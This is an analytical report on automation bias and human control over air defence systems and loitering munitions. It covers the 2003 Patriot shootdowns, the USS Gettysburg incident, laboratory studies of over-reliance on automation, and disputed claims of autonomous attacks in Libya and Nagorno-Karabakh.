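After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, according to Hawley. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten under pressure that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found an F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged the aircraft.

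In Hawley's account, the track had no real object behind it, so the computer did not mistake the jet for a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, wrote instead that the aircraft had been classified as an attacking ballistic missile. If Hawley is right, the way to prevent the launch was to question whether the track was real, since identifying aircraft more carefully would not have helped.

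Nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18, unlike in the airliner cases, where people gave the order or pressed the button. The commanders had added a human step, but the system treated an instruction to get ready as permission to fire. An army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley called the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

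Between the two losses, a US Air Force F-16 pilot who had learned that a radar had targeted him misidentified a Patriot battery and fired on it.

### A design for a different war

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. The board traced the friendly-fire incidents to three shortcomings, but warned that it often had too little data to establish exact causes. First, the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. Second, the different air defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly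 aircraft.

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones:

share of false alarms = 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) = 0.31

Almost a third of the missile symbols would then be wrong, even though the software would have classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. With 900 enemy missiles, the same software would get fewer than one missile symbol in 200 wrong. Trusting the display would be dangerous in the first war but reasonable in the second, and the crew can't tell from the symbol which kind of war it is in.

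The real figures are consistent with this. Bode and Watts cite 11 Patriot engagements in total. Subtracting the nine ballistic missiles leaves only the two friendly jets. If both counts are right, the Tornado was the only target that Patriot crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the campaign.

### Hawley's findings

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* he traces the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. Patriot operated lower, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace. Its automatic mode was almost all or nothing, and operators had few ways to influence an engagement without taking it over. Hawley's early studies found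 that the mode's rules worked badly in unusual situations, and the army initially instructed crews not to use the mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The army was very pleased with the result and ignored reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then put less experienced people in the crews and trained them less. Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 losses, a senior technical specialist on the army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

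The army's own board criticised the training for its "rote drills". The army judged crews ready when they could carry out the set procedures they had learned. Hawley thought this training made the operators as inflexible as the software, because neither could handle a situation outside the routine. A 1987 American law required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences could fire. In Hawley's experience, officials considered such requirements met even with little more than a "warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

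He proposed three remedies. Users should accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it and when to check. Crews should practise on difficult cases that extend their understanding. And developers should test designs with expert operators while there is still time to change them. The Pentagon usually fixes the requirements first and leaves most serious testing until the design is nearly complete.

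Hawley's account calls for some caution because, as he tells it, events proved him right. He also admits that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors will happen but not when or how often. His main finding is still well supported, because the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both identified training crews to trust the system as a factor.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software that includes the 2003 losses among its cases, offers a rival explanation. It traces such accidents to the gap between the people who write the software and those who use it. Its evidence includes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. On this view, better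 contact between users and programmers would have prevented the failure, even without any change in crew culture. Hawley describes the 2003 losses as "normal accidents", meaning that complex systems will produce some failures whatever people do. The two explanations differ on whether such accidents are inevitable, but Hawley's third remedy would close much of the gap between users and programmers.

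### Aegis and the USS Gettysburg

The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, but the navy uses it differently. Kahn and colleagues compared the two to find out whether an organisation can create or reduce automation bias. Both systems can identify tracks by themselves, recommend targets for a person to engage, or run in automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Aegis crews can switch on automatic rules one at a time, for example to send identification signals only to aircraft within a certain area. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

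Navy training also encouraged more doubt about the equipment. A 1991 manual warned that the identification system might be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an unknown contact. But if time was short and the correct reply did not come, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice would stop doubting its equipment when time was short, and would treat a missing reply the same way as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

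Kahn and colleagues conclude that the navy favoured human decisions and the army favoured the machine's, and that neither approach removes the risk. Their evidence of the risk in the navy's approach is the Vincennes shootdown. They say Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, which goes further than the official investigation did. The comparison between the services is plausible, but it rests on a few accidents in very different settings, and a cruiser has a much larger crew than a Patriot cabin.

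A month after the study appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier Harry S. Truman, which it was escorting in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the navy's 152-page investigation in detail. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

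The Gettysburg had reached the Red Sea only three days earlier. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The identification equipment had also broken down repeatedly and had not been properly repaired. After American strikes on Yemen, the Houthis responded with drones and missiles faster than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object. Later, people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

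Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, they called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. In a summary reposted by Seawaves, the navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's watch officer did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

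The Gettysburg case weakens the idea that putting people in charge protects against over-trust. The investigators attributed the launch to the captain's decision, not to an automatic mode, but they also found a "false belief" that Link 16 and the identification system were working. The crew over-trusted the data even though the navy had left the decision to fire to people. In both this case and the Tornado shootdown, crews expecting an attack took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy, although the equipment that should have carried the signal was unreliable. The navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, so the crew were not solely at fault.

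### What experiments have measured

Accidents can't show how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, because nobody records the times when a crew doubted the machine and was right. Experiments can measure this rate, but very few have looked at military decisions, and most of the participants were not soldiers.

The largest of these studies is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from a human or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators trust AI more without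 making them better at spotting its errors.

Older laboratory studies of flying found larger effects. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had reliable instruments, and half also had a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

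Professionals can also rely too much on automation. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed a fire. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested how an automated system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. People without flight training performed several tasks at once while the system monitored engine readings. They noticed about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. They also did well when watching the system was their only task. A Patriot operator who has seen months of correct tracks and also has a radio to answer is in much the same position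 as the group that missed most of the failures. But these figures should not be read as error rates for air defence crews, because an operator who waits may die, while a student in a laboratory risks nothing by waiting.

### How far training and design can help

Hawley considered automatic modes necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, and thought that wary, expert crews could use them sensibly. He pointed to organisations that do dangerous work reliably, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, where people constantly try to catch small errors before they grow. He did not think that Patriot units met that standard, and he doubted that "adequately trained" had a clear meaning for this kind of supervision.

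After 2003, the army made improvements by adding oversight of engagement decisions, using cases like the two shootdowns in training and teaching crews how to question a classification. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and its personnel system still moved operators on before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, Hawley saw crews make the same kinds of mistakes.

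Bode and Watts conclude that stringent training is a precondition for meaningful control but "not a panacea", because the software is too complex for operators to understand fully and they have too little time. In situations like those of 2003, they argue, the requirements for human control are typically lacking, "if not impossible to meet". That is too strong for the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had a minute and the board thought that waiting would probably have revealed the mistake. A crew that had practised recognising false alarms, and whose rules allowed a short delay, might well have held its fire. Their argument is stronger for ballistic missiles, where a delay can make the interceptor launch too late.

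Better design would have done more for the F/A-18, because judgement about aircraft could not have helped a tactical director who did not realise that "ready" meant "fire". A warning on his display or a separate launch command would have dealt with that problem. The Defense Science Board also asked for changes to software and displays along with training. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service, and recommends that officials certify designs before they award a contract. "Fixed" overstates it, since Aegis and Patriot have both been corrected while in service, but those corrections came after crews had shot down friendly aircraft.

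After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. The people giving approval had a wider view of the sky than the crew that shot down the Tornado. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request approval, and in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the rule was never tested in that war.

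## How loitering munitions are designed and supervised

A loitering munition can circle for as long as its fuel or battery lasts, so its operators could have far more time to check a target than a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile. How much of that time they use depends partly on the design. Some models let an operator watch a video feed and pick the target late in the flight, while others require people to make their last decision before launch.

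### One flight from launch to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries describes the Harop in enough detail to show how a flight works. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher somewhere in a valley 80 kilometres away.

The commander's staff first choose and program a holding area, where the munition will circle. This area determines which people and objects the munition could reach, so the staff need to know about villages, roads and friendly troops in the valley. Some of this information may be hours old by the time of the attack.

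Someone then orders the launch. This sends an armed aircraft into the area before anyone has picked a target, whereas launching most missiles is also the decision to attack. Software flies the route while the operator follows the aircraft's progress and can redirect it to another area.

When the munition is over the valley, the operator searches for targets with its daylight and infrared cameras. Some other models have software that marks possible targets in the picture. This helps a tired operator, but one who waits for the marks will mostly judge objects the software has already found. The operator may also trust the software too much, as Patriot crews did. A camera zoomed in on one truck also shows little of the street around it.

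When the launcher appears, the operator selects it on the screen and orders the attack. Bode and Watts quote an official at Elbit Systems, another Israeli maker, describing target selection as "really just dragging and dropping an icon on the screen". The operator makes the same gesture whether they have studied the object for ten minutes or two seconds.

The software then keeps the launcher in the camera's view and steers the munition as it dives. As with an interceptor drone, the munition attacks the target the operator chose only if the software does not switch to another object, such as a similar vehicle passing in front.

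Until shortly before impact, the operator can still wave the munition off, for example because a civilian has walked into view. In an invented example, the dive begins 1,500 metres from the target at 50 metres per second. The munition can no longer turn away in the last 200 metres, and the video picture, the operator's reaction and the command take 3 seconds in total:

time for a wave-off = (1,500 − 200) ÷ 50 − 3 = 23 seconds

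If the munition flew at 100 metres per second, the operator would have 10 seconds to wave it off. As with the veto over an automatic gun, the attack goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. But unlike the gun's operator, the Harop's operator has already looked at the target and chosen it.

Bode and Watts find four points of control in the maker's description: the choice of area, changes to the flight path, the visual check and the wave-off. The visual check probably matters most, because it is the only point where a person must judge a particular object before the attack can begin.

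If the operator calls off an attack, the Harop can circle and attack again. Operators of some other models can recover a munition that has not exploded. A munition that cannot be recovered will be lost whether or not it hits anything, so its operator has a reason to accept a doubtful target as the battery runs down.

### The video link and what happens without it

The operator supervises the flight from a ground control station, usually a rugged laptop or tablet. The station shows the munition's position, height, speed and camera picture, and sends commands back over a two-way radio link. The visual check and the wave-off both depend on this link.

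The Switchblade 300, an American model small enough for a backpack, and the Turkish Kargu-2 use line-of-sight links, which hills and buildings can block. The Kargu-2 has a range of 5 kilometres, or 10 with an added antenna, so the radio rather than the battery seems to set the limit. Over longer distances, the curve of the earth also gets in the way. On flat ground, a radio link reaches roughly this far, with the distance in kilometres and the heights in metres:

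distance = 4.1 × (√antenna height + √munition height)

An operator with an antenna 2 metres high loses contact with a munition 40 kilometres away once it drops below about 70 metres. If the munition dives vertically at 50 metres per second, the operator is out of contact for only the last second and a half. A ridge between them could cut the link much earlier.

An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting on the same frequencies. Jamming satellite navigation makes it harder for the munition to determine its position, but the operator can still command it. One remedy is for the operator to steer by the camera picture, which requires a working link. If an enemy jams both, only the munition's own software can guide it.

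The effect of losing the link on human control depends on when it fails and what the software is allowed to do. If the operator has not yet chosen a target, a munition that needs this choice cannot attack, and can only circle, fly to a set point or crash. If the operator has already chosen, tracking software can complete the attack, but nobody can abort it. If the software may also choose targets, losing the link turns a supervised weapon into an autonomous one at a time its own side did not choose. Watts and Bode (2023) do not say in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* which of these would happen with the Harop, the Switchblade 300 or the Russian Lancet-3.

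In 2020 Wahid Nawabi, AeroVironment's chief executive, suggested a compromise for future versions of the Switchblade. The software would find a target and the operator would do little more than confirm it, which needs only a short burst of communication. The operator would still approve each attack, but might see one image instead of several minutes of video and could not count on having a link to call the attack off. On Sharkey's scale, the operator would move from deliberating about a target to approving one that a program has selected.

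### The main designs

The table sets out what makers and analysts say about six designs. The first five are in Watts and Bode's catalogue, and the details of the sixth, the Shahed-136, come from Bode and Watts.

| Design | Flying time | How the target is chosen | Last human decision | Can a person wave it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | 9 hours | software matches a radar signal | launch | not in the basic design |
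| Harop (Israel) | 9 hours | operator, on video | attack or wave-off | yes |
| Switchblade 300 (US) | 15 minutes | operator, on video | attack or wave-off | yes |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | 30 minutes | operator, according to the maker since 2021 | attack or wave-off | yes |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | 40 minutes | operator on video, or software | depends on the mode | no information |
| Shahed-136 (Iran) | no figure | planners enter coordinates | launch, or possibly new coordinates in flight | no information |

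The basic Harpy, which needs no approval after launch, breaks off its dive and circles again if the radar it is attacking switches off. The loss of the signal triggers this abort automatically, so unlike a wave-off, it does not require a person to see or decide anything.

Israel Aerospace Industries developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely. Its Mini Harpy, shown in 2019, has both a radio seeker and cameras. It can attack a transmitting radar by itself, or the seeker can point the camera at the radar so that an operator can look before approving the attack. A human check on radar targets is therefore technically possible, but it takes time, and the company designed the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for only a few seconds.

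Some analysts describe the Harop as homing in on radars without human help, while its maker describes it as a camera-guided weapon with a human in the loop. The catalogue groups the Harop with the anti-radar weapons but lists only cameras among its sensors, which fits the maker's account better.

With the Switchblade 300, the operator marks a target on the screen and arms the munition, which then follows the target even if it moves. Its maker, AeroVironment, also sells equipment that passes a target's location from a surveillance drone to the Switchblade. One person may then identify the target and another attack it, in which case the operator who watches the video provides a second check only if prepared to disagree with the first identification.

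STM, the maker of the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor aircraft, has changed how it describes the weapon. It used to advertise "both autonomous and manual modes" and "deep learning algorithms", which learn from examples. A company video from 2018 showed the munition detecting and attacking a parked pick-up truck. After a UN report in 2021 suggested that forces in Libya might have used the Kargu-2 without supervision, STM said that a human controlled every mission and that the weapon used autonomy only for navigation. Its chief executive at the time also said the software could tell people, animals and vehicles apart. The new description may reflect a change in the product, a clearer account of it or only a change in marketing. The older advertising also does not prove that the autonomous mode worked well.

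ZALA Aero, the maker of the Lancet-3, calls it "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". "A given target" could mean a particular object that a person has chosen or any object of a chosen type, and a person has much less control in the second case. The Lancet-3 also transmits live video, and an operator can steer it by hand, send it to coordinates or combine the two. Its targeting software appears to work mainly against stationary objects.

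The Shahed-136 hardly counts as a loitering munition, because in its usual form it strikes fixed coordinates and does not wait for or select a target. Bode and Watts mention that it may be able to receive new coordinates in flight, but that would only change where it strikes. Control over it is closer to control over a cruise missile, where the dangers are an outdated coordinate, a navigation error or civilians at the target.

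A loitering munition's strike can therefore be predictable without being supervised, or the reverse. Nobody watches through a camera as a Shahed-136 of this kind approaches, but its planners know where it is supposed to hit. A Harop's operator can see the target but may not have known at launch where it would be. Several loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3, can also fly to fixed coordinates, in which case they work much like the Shahed.

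### Radar signals, vehicles and people as targets

A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. The Harpy's profile is a set of radio frequencies. An air defence radar has to transmit to work, and houses, cars and people give off no such signal, so the profile excludes almost everything in a landscape. It still has to be precise enough to exclude the civil radars at airports and on ships.

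A vehicle's image is a much looser target profile than a list of radar frequencies. A tank looks different from the front and the side, in snow, in shadow or under a net, so the software must accept many different images as "tank". The more varied these images are, the more likely the software is to accept something else as well, such as a tractor with a warm engine in an infrared picture. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) stress that users need to understand what might trigger an attack. This is harder when software has learned to recognise targets from examples, because nobody can list every image it will accept, whereas an operator can read a list of radar frequencies.

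Software that detects every person in a street might still be unable to identify who is a civilian, who is wounded and who is trying to surrender. Kayser and Pletsch point out that people's legal protection changes with the context and what they do. A single image often does not contain that information, so a careful human operator looking at the same image may not have it either.

A radar signal avoids most of these recognition problems, but a correct match shows only that a certain kind of radar is transmitting. The laws of war also require an attacker to consider the harm to civilians and whether the target offers a military advantage at that time. The enemy may have parked the radar beside a block of flats, or a bus may have stopped next to it. The attacker's own side may have captured it, or a ceasefire may have begun since the launch. In each case the signal would be the same, and the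 Harpy's automatic abort would not respond.

Defenders of the Harpy can argue that planners consider civilians when they choose the area. This argument is stronger for a twenty-minute flight over uninhabited desert than for a flight of several hours over a town, where planners would have to foresee where both the radar and the civilians will be. Kayser and Pletsch therefore want users to be able to limit the area, duration and types of target tightly enough to predict the effects of an attack. Narrowing the list of frequencies makes a wrong match less likely, but it does not protect civilians who are near the right radar.

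### What the catalogue found

Makers advertise most of the 24 models in the 2023 catalogue as having a human in the loop. Bode and Watts report that, for a majority of the models, makers or analysts say an operator can call off an attack (a "wave-off"). All 24 seem to have at least some automated navigation. The main form of autonomy in these weapons in 2023 was thus flying to an area and around it.

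Evidence on targeting is thinner. Sources attributed target or object recognition software to at least eight models, including the Kargu-2 and both sizes of Switchblade. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for two models, the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3. The Lancet-3 is not among the eight, although its maker says it can find targets by itself. The Israeli company Rafael advertises "computer vision", which many engineers would call a kind of AI, for its Spike Firefly. The figure of two models is therefore best read as a count of claims, since it depends a good deal on what companies chose to call their software.

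Bode and Watts also conclude that the munitions they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to identify, select and strike targets without further human intervention. This holds for some important models, but their own figures support it for only 12 of the 24: the eight with recognition software, plus the Harpy, the Harop, the Lancet-3 and Taiwan's anti-radar Chien Hsiang. For many of the others, the evidence concerns software that follows a target after an operator has selected it.

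The figures on weapons aimed at people have a similar problem. In a blog post of June 2023, Bode and Watts wrote that 14 of the 24 models had "anti-personnel target profiles". Their report, however, gives 14 as the number of models that can carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal to kill or wound people. A target profile is what the software reacts to, and a weapon can carry this kind of warhead without having a profile for people. For example, the operator of a Switchblade 300 can pick out a person on video and kill them even if the software has no such profile. The figure shows that makers expect soldiers to use many of these weapons against people, but not that 14 models can recognise people as targets.

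Bode and Watts's count of 18 models advertised for populated areas is more directly relevant to human control. In a town, an operator has to watch doors, side streets and passers-by through one small camera, and buildings may interrupt the link to the munition. Makers promise precision, and a munition that can wait and turn away may well be safer than a mortar shell fired at the same street, provided the operator notices a passer-by in time.

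Supervision also depends on how many munitions each operator controls. The Polish company WB Group says that one person can control up to ten of its Warmates in a coordinated attack, and STM has spoken of groups of up to twenty Kargu-2s. Such a group could still have a "human in the loop" if the person approves each target. But no one can study ten video feeds at once, so software would do most of the searching or it would go undone.

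### Newer designs

Since 2023, companies have announced more weapons whose software can keep working when the link to the operator fails. In October 2024 the American company Anduril presented the Bolt-M, a small munition that takes off vertically. According to Anduril, the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike, and the software can complete the attack if contact is lost. The operator therefore still chooses the target, but can't call off the attack once the link fails, even though the weapon was built for those conditions.

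The German company Helsing announced the HX-2 in December 2024. It says the munition can search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection, while a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an operator cannot supervise or intervene without a link. Both can be true if the operator approves the target while connected and the software then finds the same object again, but Helsing's wording does not limit the HX-2 to that case.

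Ukrainian officials reported in 2025 that Russia had fitted some of its own versions of the Shahed with cameras and radio links. An operator could steer such a drone towards an object seen during the flight. This gives the operator more control than fixed coordinates do and makes the drone more like a loitering munition.

Most of these claims come from sellers or from an enemy's examination of wreckage, so they call for as much caution as the older brochures. But they do show that the catalogue's finding of only two models with AI no longer reflects what companies offer.

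### Available, switched on and used

It takes separate evidence to show that a loitering munition has software that can select a target, that the software was active on a given flight, and that it selected the target the munition hit. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. Public discussion often confuses these facts.

A brochure, demonstration or public statement can suggest that a capability exists. In early 2023, for example, Nawabi said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Wreckage may also contain a processor powerful enough to recognise images. None of this evidence shows that a customer received the software, or that a commander allowed a unit to turn it on.

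Evidence that a mode was switched on would have to come from the settings for that mission, from orders or from the operators. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons require the user to set limits for every mission, while others offer several ready-made modes. Setting limits each time makes the user think about the area and target of that mission. A ready-made mode is quicker, but a tired crew can leave it on from the previous mission.

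Even when a munition's autonomous mode was active, the operator may have picked the target by hand before the software found anything. Video from the munition's camera shows that its link to the operator worked for at least part of the flight, but usually doesn't show whether a person or the software first selected the target. The munition's log could show this, if the attacker's armed forces keep one and are willing to release it.

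Bode and Watts worry that armies will eventually use these unused capabilities to gain an advantage, since no specific treaty forbids it. Jamming makes this plausible, because a commander whose munitions keep losing contact with their operators has an obvious reason to let the software choose targets. But a capability that nobody has switched on is only a warning about future practice. STM's old advertisements are reasonable evidence that the company once offered an autonomous mode for the Kargu-2, but not that anyone in Libya turned it on or that the software chose a target there.

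## Loitering munitions in war: how predictable are the time, place and target of an attack?

An operator in Libya who picked the Kargu-2's targets on video would have had about as much control over each strike as the pilot of an ordinary armed drone. If the software picked them instead, the people who launched the munition may have learned what it hit only afterwards. Bode and Watts discuss this difference as a form of unpredictability, a term that covers three separate problems.

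A munition is technically unpredictable if it does something its designers did not foresee. ARI's example is image-recognition software trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. A munition is operationally unpredictable if it works as designed but its user cannot say when, where or what it will strike. Even a user who knows the target may not know the wider effects of hitting it, such as how far a fire will spread or how a foreign government will respond.

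Better testing can reduce technical unpredictability but does little to reduce operational unpredictability. A Harpy that works perfectly still dives on whichever matching radar happens to transmit. Bode and Watts write that a munition's actions also become harder to foresee as its task and surroundings become more complex and as more systems work together.

### Square kilometres and hours

In a hypothetical example, a commander sends a munition to search an area of 5 by 4 kilometres, or 20 square kilometres. The munition attacks anything its software identifies as a certain type of military truck. Civilian trucks that the software would misidentify as this type appear at a rate of one per hour per 100 square kilometres, and the munition detects all of them in its search area.

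expected number of wrong matches = 0.01 × area in square kilometres × hours

In 15 minutes the munition would meet an average of 0.05 such trucks, or about one in every twenty flights. In six hours, if it didn't find a real target first, it would meet an average of 1.2, and the chance of meeting at least one would be about 70 per cent. If the commander also enlarged the area to 200 square kilometres, the average would be 12, although the software would be the same in all three cases.

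Bode and Watts give flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres for current munitions designed for use against people. A circle with a radius of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,850.

Range and flight time are poor measures of unpredictability when an operator has to select the target. The operator sees a civilian truck on a screen and can leave it alone, and a longer flight gives more time to look. A howitzer with a range of 30 kilometres can reach some 2,800 square kilometres, but its crew picks an aim point before every shot. Bode and Watts cite range and flight time for all the munitions they discuss, which overstates the unpredictability of those that people supervise throughout.

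### Libya: one paragraph about the Kargu-2

In March 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, were fighting General Khalifa Haftar's troops and allied militias. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting in a report of more than 500 pages, one paragraph of which became famous.

In a passage reproduced by Bode and Watts, the Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and named the Kargu-2 as an example of the autonomous systems. It said these were "programmed to attack targets" even with no data link to an operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

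The Panel's wording does not establish that such a weapon attacked soldiers on its own, although news organisations around the world presented the incident as the first time this had happened. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone hit any particular convoy. "Remotely engaged" fits an attack by a distant operator at least as well as one by independent software. "Programmed" and "capability" describe what the munition could do, and the Panel did not state which mode it was in during a given attack. The Panel mentioned "significant casualties" in the battle but did not say outright that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

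A munition also doesn't need software that selects targets to fly without a data link. In a 2018 video, the Kargu-2's maker, STM, advertised that it could "autonomously fire-and-forget" after someone had entered the target's coordinates. Used this way, the munition needs no connection after launch, but a person has chosen where it will strike. Only the Panel's word "find" clearly suggests that the munition searches for a target.

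STM denied the story. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". A spokesperson called the Panel's information "speculative, unverified". But STM had a commercial interest in denying it, and the company had earlier advertised an autonomous mode, which contradicts Güleryüz's claim. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed only how it described the product. A maker may also not know how fighters abroad set up a munition on a particular day.

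It is reasonably well documented that the government's forces used the Kargu-2, including against a Pantsir air defence vehicle that had no wider network to protect it. As Bode and Watts say clearly in their report, nobody has published evidence showing who or what selected the targets. In their blog post a month later, however, they summarised the Panel as arguing that the Kargu-2 attacked militias "autonomously", which is a stronger claim than the text they had quoted.

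Another loitering munition, the Polish Warmate, turned up in Libya. Its maker confirmed that a photograph from April 2020 showed a dismantled Warmate, but who operated it is unknown, and it may never have attacked anything.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a larger scale in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, from 27 September to 10 November 2020. It owned about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all designed in Israel, according to SIPRI estimates cited by Bode and Watts. At first, it used them mainly against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas.

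There is good evidence that these attacks took place. Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted strike videos daily and showed them on large screens in Baku, and the open-source analysts at Oryx catalogued the destroyed equipment. But these sources don't show which model was used in most of the strikes. Some 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, and nobody can say how many were killed by loitering munitions.

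Almost all public information about the human role comes from manufacturers. Elbit Systems calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but also says that it strikes "operator-designated targets" and that an operator can abort until two seconds before impact. The makers of the Harop and Orbiter 1K also promise a human in the loop, although early press coverage described the Orbiter 1K as able to scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently. Bode and Watts infer that the three munitions may be technically able to attack without a human assessment, but found no evidence that Azerbaijan used them that way.

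One reported operation comes closer to an attack triggered by a sensor. Azerbaijan is said to have converted old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as bait. When the Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, Harops located the signals and dived on the radars, according to Joël Postma, an analyst quoted by Bode and Watts. It isn't clear whether an operator looked at each radar through the Harop's camera first. Even without that check, Azerbaijan's commanders would have known roughly when the radars would transmit, because they controlled the bait. That makes such a trap much more predictable than a Harpy waiting for hours over an area.

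An earlier attack shows how little the type of weapon reveals about the decision to use it. During fighting in April 2016, a Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers and killed seven of them, according to Armenia's defence ministry. A Time journalist later asked whether they were the first people killed by a "killer robot". The Harop's operator normally selects the target on video, so a person probably chose the bus, but no public record confirms this.

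### Ukraine before the latest software

By January 2023, Russia and Ukraine had used at least six types of loitering munition between them. Bode and Watts found that the makers generally promised a human in the loop here too, though they left some gaps in what they disclosed.

Operators of Russia's KUB-BLA can enter coordinates, so that they know where it should strike, or load an image of the target. If they load an image, the munition apparently searches for a match, and it is unclear whether anyone has to approve what it finds. Many English-language reports said that the KUB used artificial intelligence to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a company fact sheet that describes recognition software but does not mention the KUB.

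On 12 March 2022 a KUB carrying about a kilogram of explosive and metal balls came down on a tall building in Podil, a historic district of central Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Russian state media later reported that troops had used the Lancet against Ukrainian soldiers in trenches, woods and houses. Neither case shows that software selected the target.

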